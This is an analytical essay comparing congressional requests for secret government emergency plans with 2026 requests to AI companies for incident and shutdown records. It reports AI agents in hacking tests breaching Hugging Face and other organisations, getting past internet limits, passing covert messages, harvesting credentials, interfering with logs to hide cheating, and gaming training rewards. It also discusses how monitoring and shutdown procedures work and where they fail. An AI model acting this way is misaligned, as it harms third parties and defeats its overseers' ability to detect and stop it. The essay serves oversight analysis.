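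In July 1987, Congress held public hearings on the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, asked Oliver North, the best-known witness, whether he had worked on plans for the continuity of government in a major disaster. Brooks had read newspaper reports of a contingency plan that would suspend the Constitution.

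Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, a fellow Democrat who was presiding, stopped Brooks's question. He said it touched on a "highly sensitive and classified area" and suggested that the committees could take it up in a closed session. Inouye had good reason to keep classified plans out of a televised hearing, and a closed session was a sensible alternative. But a simple denial that any plan would suspend the Constitution would have revealed nothing useful to an enemy. The exchange did not settle the rumor, and twenty years later DeFazio's constituents had similar fears about Bush's annexes.

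### The relocation after September 11

On September 11, 2001, the Bush administration began sending senior civilian officials to secret sites outside Washington, where about 100 at a time lived and worked in case an attack destroyed the capital. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement on March 1, 2002. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, then complained that the White House had not told him about it. Aides to Senator Robert Byrd, who was third in line for the presidency as president pro tempore of the Senate, said that he had not been told either.

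It is hard to see what security purpose this served in Byrd's case. The relocated officials were supposed to run the government for whoever survived to lead it, and that person could have been Byrd. A few congressional leaders could have known that the arrangement existed without knowing the addresses. The White House held its classified briefing for leaders on its nuclear contingency plans the same month, though it is unclear whether the complaints prompted it.

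The episode is also one of the few known leaks of a continuity plan in operation. Leaders who had not been told about the relocation were very unlikely to be the source. At the White House's request, the newspaper did not name the officials or identify the two main sites, so the public learned of the policy but not the details most useful to an attacker.

### What auditors found in agency plans

Congress has had much better access to agencies' continuity-of-operations plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read them. These plans were also kept from the public in full. Petersen (2005), in *Executive Branch Continuity of Operations (COOP)*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, noted that parts of some plans were available but that complete ones were not, because of their sensitivity.

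In a February 2004 report, GAO assessed 34 plans that major civilian agencies had in place in October 2002. FEMA had told agencies to identify their essential functions first and then make much the same preparations that Bush's directive later required. GAO compared the plans with this guidance, and no agency could document that it had followed all of it.

The worst problem was at the first step, deciding which functions were essential. Plans listed anywhere from 3 to 399 "essential" functions. One department's list included providing speeches and articles for its secretary and deputy secretary but left out nine of its ten high-impact programs. An agency that misjudges what is essential will move the wrong people to its alternate site and protect the wrong records, even if it plans everything else well.

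GAO partly blamed FEMA, which had not given agencies clear criteria for choosing essential functions or systematically checked their plans. FEMA issued new guidance in 2004. GAO reviewed agencies' plans again, as they stood that May, and found that they had improved. Several agencies and bureaus without plans in 2002 had since written them. Most plans still fell short of the guidance, and agencies were still inconsistent about which functions they called essential.

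In these audits GAO mostly reviewed documents, so it could not establish whether staff would reach an alternate site in a real emergency and find working telephones there. Agency plans are also less sensitive than plans for the survival of the presidency, so a method that suits agency plans might be too risky for presidential ones. Even so, GAO showed that outsiders can read secret emergency plans, find serious faults and describe them publicly without giving an attacker much help. For example, knowing that an unnamed department overvalued speechwriting would not help an attacker stop that department from relocating.

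Secrecy can also cause mistakes inside the government. In 2008, for example, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained about classified homeland security directives, partly because state, local and private-sector officials would have to deal with a homemade bomb or a cyberattack but could not read the policy for doing so.

The committee did little with its finding. In its report, it "strongly urges" agencies to reconsider but concedes that classification was ultimately up to the executive branch. FAS called this "anemic," pointing out that the committee could have ordered unclassified versions or required agencies to justify the secrecy. FAS also cited Vaughn Walker, a federal judge in California who had just written in a surveillance case that the executive's authority to protect national security information was "neither exclusive nor absolute." That was one trial judge's opinion,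 but the committee controlled the department's budget and could have demanded more without settling the constitutional question.

### Section 1744 and the boat-strike orders

The armed services committees have done the most to turn requests for secret plans into a legal right. Their effort followed a memo that Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary, signed on May 8, 2019. Ryan and Jaffe's *Memo* (2019), a Washington Post report, disclosed that Shanahan's memo set criteria for giving Congress information about military plans and orders. Officials were to judge whether a request had "a relationship to the legislative function" and were encouraged to offer a summary instead of the plan, according to The Washington Times (2019). Talking Points Memo attributed the policy to fears that members could not keep military plans confidential.

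Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Mac Thornberry, its senior Republican, jointly objected that the Pentagon should not decide what deserved legislative oversight. They also rejected the suggestion that Congress was a security risk and told the department it was "not in a position to evaluate" whether the committees were worthy of classified information. A spokesman for Shanahan replied that the policy was meant to increase information-sharing, CNN (2019) reported.

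Smith and Thornberry promised to respond in the annual defense authorization bill. Section 1744 of the act that Congress passed that December covers execute orders, which start or direct a military operation. If the chair or the senior minority member of a defense committee asks in writing, the defense secretary must let the committee review such orders within 30 days. The secretary must also send a quarterly report that lists and summarizes the orders in effect. A later law, section 1067 of the 2025 defense act, requires the Pentagon to send, within 15 days, copies of new or revised orders issued at the direction of the president or the secretary.

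Section 1744 lets a committee's senior minority member make a binding request without the chair's support, a right the minority party rarely has. It also doesn't let officials decide whether a committee needs to see an order. If such a law had covered the continuity annexes in 2007, DeFazio's committee could have cited a deadline when the White House turned it down.

The law was tested in September 2025, when the United States began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs. On September 23, Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, its senior Democrat, requested the orders behind the campaign (Reed and Wicker 2025). They named eleven aides with security clearances to review the orders and complained that the Pentagon had not been sending the quarterly reports. In a second letter, in October,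 they asked for any Justice Department opinion on whether the strikes were legal. The committee had received neither the orders nor an opinion when it released both letters.

Defense One (2025), citing CNN, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had forbidden military officials to discuss the strikes with lawmakers without prior approval. The ban also covered subjects such as missile defense and weapons buying. By December the Pentagon had missed the 15-day deadline to produce the boat-strike orders, according to The New York Times' *A Frustrated Congress Pushes the Pentagon to Produce Its Boat Strike Orders* (2025).

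Congress responded by threatening the budget of Hegseth's office. The Senate committee had already proposed withholding a quarter of the office's total funds until the Pentagon complied with section 1744. The compromise 2026 defense bill put only a quarter of the office's travel money at risk. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Bill Mandates Hegseth Briefings on Drug-Boat Strikes* (2025) reported that Hegseth would have to hand over unedited video of the strikes and brief lawmakers, and the Times reported that the penalty also applied to the execute orders. Negotiators from the two chambers added the provisions, according to The Hill's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos*. President Trump signed the bill that month.

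The penalty was not enough, and in June 2026 the Senate committee approved a 2027 defense bill that would let Hegseth's office spend no more than 25 percent of its travel money until the committee received overdue material, again including unedited strike videos. Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing, boat strikes* reported that the committee also wanted investigations of civilian deaths in Yemen and at a girls' school in Iran, where an American missile had killed at least 165 people. The Daily Beast reported that Republican Sen. Roger Wicker led the senators behind the demand, so it was not simply partisan.

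By then, Hegseth had shown members of the armed services committees video of a September 2025 attack that reportedly killed survivors of an earlier strike on the same boat, but he had refused to release it publicly. Defense News's June list of overdue items does not include the execute orders. The Pentagon may have provided them, or the senators may have moved on to other demands.

In the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), issued on July 21 about the House's version of the 2027 defense bill, the administration "strongly opposes attaching riders that limit the travel of senior officials." It was objecting to a section on navigation systems, but the same reasoning would apply to the Senate's demand for strike videos. Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026.

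Section 1744 made noncompliance easy to prove and united senior members of both parties in demanding the orders, but the orders were still not delivered on time. The operations continued, and by June 16, 2026, the military had disclosed 64 boat strikes that killed at least 191 people. A right of access that takes many months to enforce is of limited use for overseeing an operation in progress, though it may be adequate for a plan that has not been carried out.

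### Leaks, errors and illegality

No member of Congress is known to have leaked an emergency plan in any of these cases, though members saw so few of the plans that this offers limited reassurance. Presidential emergency action documents have never leaked, but apparently no committee has ever had one. The best evidence that Congress can be trusted comes from the agency plans that GAO read, which contained less dangerous secrets.

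The evidence that secrecy hides errors is stronger. GAO found basic mistakes in plans that had passed through their own agencies, and the appropriators found directives that the people carrying them out could not read. Officials had written these plans without bad intentions, but few outsiders were in a position to criticize them.

The record contains less evidence of illegality. The early emergency drafts contained measures that courts might well have struck down, but no president is known to have used them. The boat strikes raise a more immediate legal question, which the committees could not properly assess without the orders and the legal opinion.

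The known cases are also a poor sample. Most came to light because a reporter found a source, an archive released records or a committee lost patience. If a White House quietly showed a plan to a few leaders and they kept the secret, there would be little public trace of it. A leak that did serious damage might itself be classified. No one can therefore calculate from these cases how often a secret plan conceals wrongdoing, or how often sharing one with Congress does harm. This problem affects GAO's audits least, because the auditors set out to examine the major civilian agencies before anyone knew what they would find. Their finding that not one agency could show it had followed all the guidance is thus stronger evidence than any of the scandals.

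## What an AI company's incident and shutdown plan contains

GAO could grade agencies' emergency plans because FEMA had told agencies what to put in them. The documents that AI companies have published suggest a similar checklist of nine parts. Triggers, decision-makers and time limits are the core of the shutdown plan. The other six parts affect whether staff can carry out a decision to stop a model, review it afterwards and safely reverse it. OpenAI's 2026 framework and incident reports cover the nine parts unevenly:

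| Part of the plan | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Examples of severe alerts, but not the full severity scale |
| Decision-makers | The teams involved, but not who has the final say |
| Time limits | 30 minutes to issue an alert, then 30 minutes to resolve it |
| Means of stopping a model | What staff stopped in July 2026, and tools under development |
| Contacts and credentials | General security measures only |
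| Notification of outsiders | A general commitment to meet legal deadlines |
| Preservation of logs | Some steps taken in July 2026, but no general rule |
| Drills | Automated tests of security controls, but no staff rehearsals |
| Conditions for restarting | General conditions, such as restricted networks and monitoring |

### The published frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, summarizes the company's "AI Safety Incident Response Plan" in about two pages. Staff may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, colleagues, users, regulators or the press. They then rate its severity, notify the right teams, contain the damage, look for the cause and work out whether the law requires a report. The summary gives no internal deadlines and does not identify who can order a stop, so a reader can't tell whether the plan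 would work.

Anthropic said in December 2025 that its framework for complying with California's law covers how it responds to safety incidents. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redacting the company's risk reports and having outsiders review them.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework relied on "alert thresholds", test results suggesting that a model was close to a dangerous ability. When a model reached one, the company would draw up a response plan, which might include pausing deployment or development if other measures seemed inadequate, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong. After one model reached the threshold for hacking ability, the company tested it more often and introduced safeguards sooner, according to *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's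 assessment of AI companies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also ties safeguards to a model's abilities, and requires them even during development if the model reaches the "Critical" level. But a company learns about those abilities through planned tests, while an emergency usually starts with something a model has already done.

China's emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety frameworks fit the first two phases, and compares its own focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An incident-response plan mostly concerns the last two. A committee that has read only a company's safety framework may therefore know a lot about how the company tests its models but little about how it would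 stop one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that gives the dates, and often the exact times, of the warnings:

| Date | Warning or event | What OpenAI did |
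|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training got past limits on internet access, and a team noticed at about that time | Reports no stop |
| June 27 | A security tool detected unusual activity on the research network | Traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that stopping was unnecessary |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
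| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Did not yet know |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Investigators found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Notified Hugging Face and blocked new runs of the test |
| July 21 | | Disclosed its role publicly |

The company used most parts of its plan in the 56 days between the first breach of its internet boundary and the public disclosure.

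In May, one team saw that the agents had begun leaving one another unauthorized messages, and responders noticed this again on June 27. But the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know that the messages existed or why they mattered. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. An earlier stop might have done more than end a breach, because some of the agents involved in July had been trained while the unauthorized messages and internet access were possible.

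The June 27 decision is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because a hacking test is bound to set off security alarms and the responders had correctly identified the test as the source. But they had also found that the agents were using an internal service in ways its operators never intended. Identifying the source did not make this activity safe, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

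On July 5 the response was much firmer. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that evaluations "were allowed to continue" after both warnings (Casar (2026)), but OpenAI's chronology shows an interruption after the second. Staff cut off the compromised service, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's developer about a flaw. The failure came at the restart, when staff had repaired the known weaknesses but had not worked out what the agents' behavior meant. Agents reached the internet again early on July 8.

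Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert sounded at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster.

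### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure the company introduced after the incident. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning.

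If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. With the two limits combined, an hour could pass between detection and a pause, even if everyone follows the procedure.

The rule's most important feature is that it puts the burden of proof on continuing. On June 27, the on-call staff appear to have asked whether they had enough reason to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have to show that there was nothing to worry about in order to continue, and uncertainty would count in favor of a pause.

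The rule would probably have helped on July 19. Half an hour after the alert was 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But this assumes OpenAI would have ranked the alert among the most severe and known what to pause. The alert concerned unusual account activity, and staff only later connected it to the hacking test.

June 27 is a harder case because the alarm was real, so a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. A responder could still have called it false because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem with training environments, the simulated tasks on which the company trains models. Staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments as false positives, which left the environments in use longer than they should have been.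 A plan therefore needs to define a false alarm as well as set a deadline for identifying one.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring after studying how these agents behaved. There is good evidence that it had monitored too little, because the monitors it already used on other work were not running on this test. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

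### From human decisions to automatic shutdown

OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." In August it was also working on a more limited measure that would end an evaluation if paged staff did not respond within a short time.

Anthropic already uses automatic stops on a smaller scale. In its internal hacking tests, a detector watches for models trying to escape the testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The detector blocks the model's action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person. Under OpenAI's rule, by contrast, staff may spend half an hour deciding whether to order a stop. However, ending one task is much less drastic than shutting down a model.

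Speed is the best argument for automating a shutdown. Agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and a plan that depends on waking the right people may be too slow for the next incident. The main argument against automation is the harm a mistaken shutdown could do. A false alarm in a research test wastes some computing time, but one that cut off a widely used model could disrupt hospitals or businesses that rely on it. Someone who learned what triggers the shutdown might also set it off on purpose.

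OpenAI's rule addresses this difference only in part, because the company describes the rule as applying mainly to training, testing and internal use. Neither its governance framework nor its technical report explains who could suspend a model already in public use, or how quickly. This is probably the largest gap in OpenAI's disclosures, since a committee is likely to care at least as much about the models its constituents use as about research prototypes.

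### Stopping every copy and restarting

"Switching off a model" can mean several things. On July 19, responders began ending individual runs of the hacking test, and by the next day they had blocked new ones. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the intrusion. It stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on July 25. On July 29, staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

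It took ten days to get from the first stop to the last known copy. A shutdown plan needs an up-to-date inventory of where each version of a model is running, or staff may follow every instruction and still miss a copy. It also has to cover the stored weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can start the model again. OpenAI moved the affected versions into restricted storage and removed the copies it could find elsewhere. In August it was building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or test, which suggests that responders lacked such tools in July.

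Companies can also take steps short of a shutdown. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its assigned tasks. The company then changed the tasks and resumed training from an earlier version.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It reviewed research workloads one at a time before letting them resume, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. This was more cautious than the July 7 restart, but the company has published only general conditions for resuming.

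Anthropic has set out more specific requirements for the outside organizations that test its models with reduced safeguards. They must normally run hacking tests without internet access, check the configuration before each test, and confirm that the task can be solved. They must also monitor the model continuously and end the run if it goes beyond the permitted scope. Confirming that tasks can be solved matters because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around the rules. In OpenAI's incident, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from the 22 percent that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

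### Notification and logs

OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the incident on July 21, and a week later it was still notifying other services whose accounts the agents had used. In its framework, OpenAI promises to report incidents to the authorities when the law requires it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies use this arrangement are unclear.

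Notifying affected organizations can depend heavily on old logs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day, as soon as it saw signs that models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, and it notified those organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

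The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August, while assembling records for outside reviewers, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January. If the company had deleted its test records after a few months, it and the affected organizations might never have known. A plan should therefore specify which records to keep, for how long, and how to search them, because a quick search can miss an incident even when the evidence still exists.

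Logs also let outsiders check a company's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the Hugging Face incident and draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the first breach in May and the slow response on July 19. An outside review is much less useful for judging how a plan performed if the agreed dates exclude the company's worst moments.

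### Contacts, credentials and drills

OpenAI sensibly publishes little about the people and passwords its plan depends on. Its framework lists encryption, detailed access records and approval by more than one person as protections for the weights of unreleased models, but it does not name the approvers. A plan also has to work when those people are asleep or when someone has stolen their credentials. The July 19 breach showed that stolen credentials are a practical concern, since the secrets the agents read included credentials for a tool meant to detect them.

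OpenAI and Anthropic both describe extensive technical testing. OpenAI is developing automated attacks on its own security controls, and Anthropic has its models try to break out of their testing environments. These exercises can show whether a barrier holds, but not whether a tired employee paged at night will know which run to stop and feel free to stop it. Neither company describes rehearsing that situation in its account of its 2026 incidents, although they may hold such rehearsals privately.

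### How a shutdown plan differs from a continuity plan

Several parts of a shutdown plan, including drills, protected records and time limits, closely resemble parts of the government plans described earlier. Bush's White House published its 12-hour limit, and OpenAI published its 30-minute limit. Both kinds of plan must also cover what happens when a decision-maker is absent. An agency names another official, whereas OpenAI intends to have software end the evaluation.

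A continuity plan is meant to keep a government running, though, while a shutdown plan is meant to stop a model, so different facts are dangerous to disclose. A continuity plan relies on spare sites, leaders and communications, which the government has to hide from an enemy. A spare copy of a model makes shutdown harder, and knowing its location helps the people trying to stop the model. The most sensitive details in a shutdown plan are the credentials that can cut a model off, the names of the people who hold them, and any gaps in the monitoring. Someone misusing a model could exploit these details to keep it running, while a saboteur could use them to shut down a service that others need.

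An AI company also has to consider that its own models might read the plan. Agents that can search internal systems for credentials could presumably find an emergency procedure kept on the same systems, even if the company withheld the plan from Congress.

A plan for surviving a nuclear attack may go decades without a real test, whereas AI companies had several occasions to use their incident and shutdown plans in the summer of 2026 alone. A committee could therefore ask for the record of how a plan performed as well as the plan itself. The five hours and 34 minutes that passed on July 19 are better evidence of OpenAI's readiness at the time than the two-page summary it had published in May.

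## What AI companies withheld from Congress in 2026 and what Congress can compel

Within ten days of OpenAI disclosing its role in the Hugging Face incident, members of Congress had written to the company for a fuller account, and they soon wrote to Anthropic as well. Both companies supplied a good deal of information but withheld their incident logs, the machine records of what models and staff did. All the requests came in letters, which the companies could legally ignore. If Congress had issued subpoenas, the companies would have had weaker grounds for refusing than the White House had in 2007.

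### The requests

The House Homeland Security Committee, which the White House had turned down in 2007, was among the first to write. On July 31, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, sent a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They requested a briefing but no documents. Public sources do not show whether the briefing took place.

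Representative Greg Casar's letters of August 10 were much more demanding. Twenty-nine House Democrats signed the one to OpenAI, which had 23 numbered questions, and 22 signed the one to Anthropic, which had 17. The signers asked both companies to publish their incident logs and to answer by August 24.

Two of the questions came close to asking about a shutdown plan. Casar and the other signers asked when OpenAI could have "halted the Hugging Face incident" and what that would have required. They also asked which internal protocols "govern when incidents of this kind must be escalated to leadership" and reported to outsiders, and whether staff had followed them. The letter to Anthropic, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) also published, asked nearly identical questions about the three incidents the company had disclosed by then.

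The signers did not ask either company for its plan. A company could answer the halting question from its own timeline and summarize its escalation rules in a page. The demand for logs went much further, because the signers wanted the logs published, not just shown to Congress.

### What the companies supplied

Anthropic replied on August 24 and OpenAI on August 31, a week late. On September 2, Casar released both replies with follow-up letters that called each "insufficient." Casar is a critic of the companies, but the letters are specific about what was missing.

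According to Casar, OpenAI pointed to material that was already public, including a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a blog post, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report, which is 38 pages long according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), provides much of the answer to the halting question.

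Casar listed nine subjects on which OpenAI had still not given full answers. One was how often its models had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its reply but did not count or describe them. Others were reports that staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, what happened to the data the agents took, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. Casar also wanted to know how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began.

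Security concerns can't explain all of these gaps. Publishing the exact task prompt might help someone reproduce the agents' behavior, but disclosing when OpenAI classified a model or whether it had called the FBI would not. Casar's list leaves out the halting question and the general question about escalation rules, but he presented it as a set of examples, so he may not have been satisfied on those points either.

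Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered a majority of the questions, including the one about its internal escalation protocols for telling leaders, affected organizations and the government. The company also gave no count of how often its models had acted outside their authorized boundaries in the past year.

Anthropic did explain some of its models' behavior. Its Mythos 5 model, it said, had recognized that publishing a harmful software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation." Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents." Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test that assurance without the logs. His objection is the best argument for letting someone outside Anthropic read the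 logs, though not necessarily the public.

Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic found a fourth in August and then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It is unclear whether Anthropic already knew of the fourth incident when it replied to Casar.

Neither follow-up letter mentions any reason the companies gave for withholding the logs. When senators pressed again in September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report," according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That statement does not explain why OpenAI held back the rest.

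### After the September deadline

Casar gave both companies until September 15 to answer in full. As far as public sources show, neither has released its logs or sent a second reply. By the deadline, senators had also begun asking questions.

On September 9, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked OpenAI whether METR and Redwood had received "unrestricted access to the orchestration and prompt logs" for the whole incident. Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation and supplied data on only one week. The investigators' report covered about two and a half weeks, so the limit may have been less severe, though it still left out the start and end of the incident. Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI's board-level safety committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

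The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, partly defended their access in a statement on redactions, writing that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." Casar would reply that the conclusions covered only the period OpenAI had agreed to. Both can be right, because investigators may see everything they need to answer a narrow question but not a broader one.

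The most serious request came the next day from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the disaster management subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Unlike Casar and Blumenthal, he belonged to the majority. He opened an investigation, put 16 questions to Altman and set a deadline of October 1. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he also sought documents on OpenAI's internal policies and procedures, and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) adds that he wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions. Of the known congressional requests, this one came closest to covering an actual shutdown plan.

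Hawley held a hearing on September 30 and invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Altman had met senators on July 29, according to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*.

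Five days is short notice for a chief executive, though OpenAI could have offered another witness or another date. The private meetings make it hard to know exactly what the company withheld from Congress. Executives may have told senators things they did not tell Casar. But a private meeting usually leaves no public record, and an executive there does not testify under oath.

The senators heard sworn testimony about the incident from outsiders. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, described how the agents tried to hide their cheating by interfering with logs. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many such incidents. News accounts from the next day, when Hawley's deadline fell, do not report whether OpenAI had answered the 16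 questions, and they mention no subpoena. No later congressional subpoena to either company has come to light.

### How 2026 compares with 2007

| | White House, 2007 | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A committee member, then its chairman and a subcommittee chairman with him | Two subcommittee chairs, groups of House Democrats and individual senators |
| Authority used | An oral request and a letter | Letters and an invitation to testify |
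| What they wanted | To read the classified annexes in a secure room | A briefing, written answers, internal documents and public release of the logs |
| What they received | Permission, reportedly, and then two refusals | Published reports, partial answers and private meetings |
| Reason for withholding | The material was "highly sensitive" | None reported for the logs |

The companies were much more forthcoming than the White House had been. DeFazio received nothing beyond the public text, while Casar could read a detailed account of how OpenAI's response had failed. But the companies chose what their accounts included. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out that the companies themselves had disclosed all of the summer's incidents and no regulator had caught any.

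DeFazio's request was also easier to grant. He wanted to read a document in a guarded room, bound by an oath, while Casar wanted the logs released to everyone, including criminals and competitors. A company can reasonably refuse to publish its logs, but it still owes Congress an explanation of why members or their staff could not read them privately. In his two follow-up letters, Casar neither mentions an offer of private access from the companies nor proposes it himself.

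In both 2007 and 2026, the lawmakers who asked had no legal means of enforcing a letter, so we can learn little about anyone's rights from the refusals. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the Homeland Security Committee in 2007, is now its senior Democrat. If the committee had issued a subpoena in 2007, Bush could have claimed executive privilege, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable claim to make.

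### Subpoenas to private companies

The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress has one. A Senate committee examining the Justice Department's failures under former Attorney General Harry Daugherty had subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. Mally refused to appear, and the Senate sent a deputy to arrest him. The Court sided with the Senate, calling the power of inquiry "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function." It reasoned that legislators need information about the conditions they want to change, and people do not always volunteer it.

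A demand for a shutdown plan fits this reasoning. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had already introduced a bill in July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI shutdowns, as The Next Web reported. A committee considering such a bill would need to know how companies now decide to shut down a model and whether their staff can do it quickly.

The Court set limits in *Watkins v. United States* (1957), writing that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure." John Watkins, a labor organizer, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past but refused to identify people who he believed had left the Communist Party. The Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear what it was investigating or how its questions were relevant.

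A committee could meet this standard for a shutdown plan by stating what it is investigating and why it needs the plan. It would have more trouble justifying a demand for every employee message that mentioned Hugging Face. Congress may not use investigations to enforce the law, so a company could also argue that a committee was trying to punish it. The company's lawyers would certainly quote Casar's August letters, which called for an investigation into each company's "culpability." The argument would probably fail if the committee was also considering legislation. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), which concerned an oil executive who refused to answer a Senate committee's questions, the Court held that Congress may seek information for legislation even if the same information could be used in a lawsuit.

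*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) adds stricter requirements, but only for subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers. The Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how good the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. It imposed this test because such subpoenas create a conflict between Congress and the president, which a subpoena to an AI company would not. The company's lawyers could still cite the Court's language about breadth when they negotiate with a committee.

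A company has few other defenses. Corporations have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate the employee. Altman could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, but he could not use that right to withhold OpenAI's plan from a committee.

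A company also can't normally ask a judge to cancel the subpoena in advance. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protects members and their aides from such suits. A company that thinks a subpoena is invalid usually has to disobey it and raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce it.

### Trade secrets before a committee

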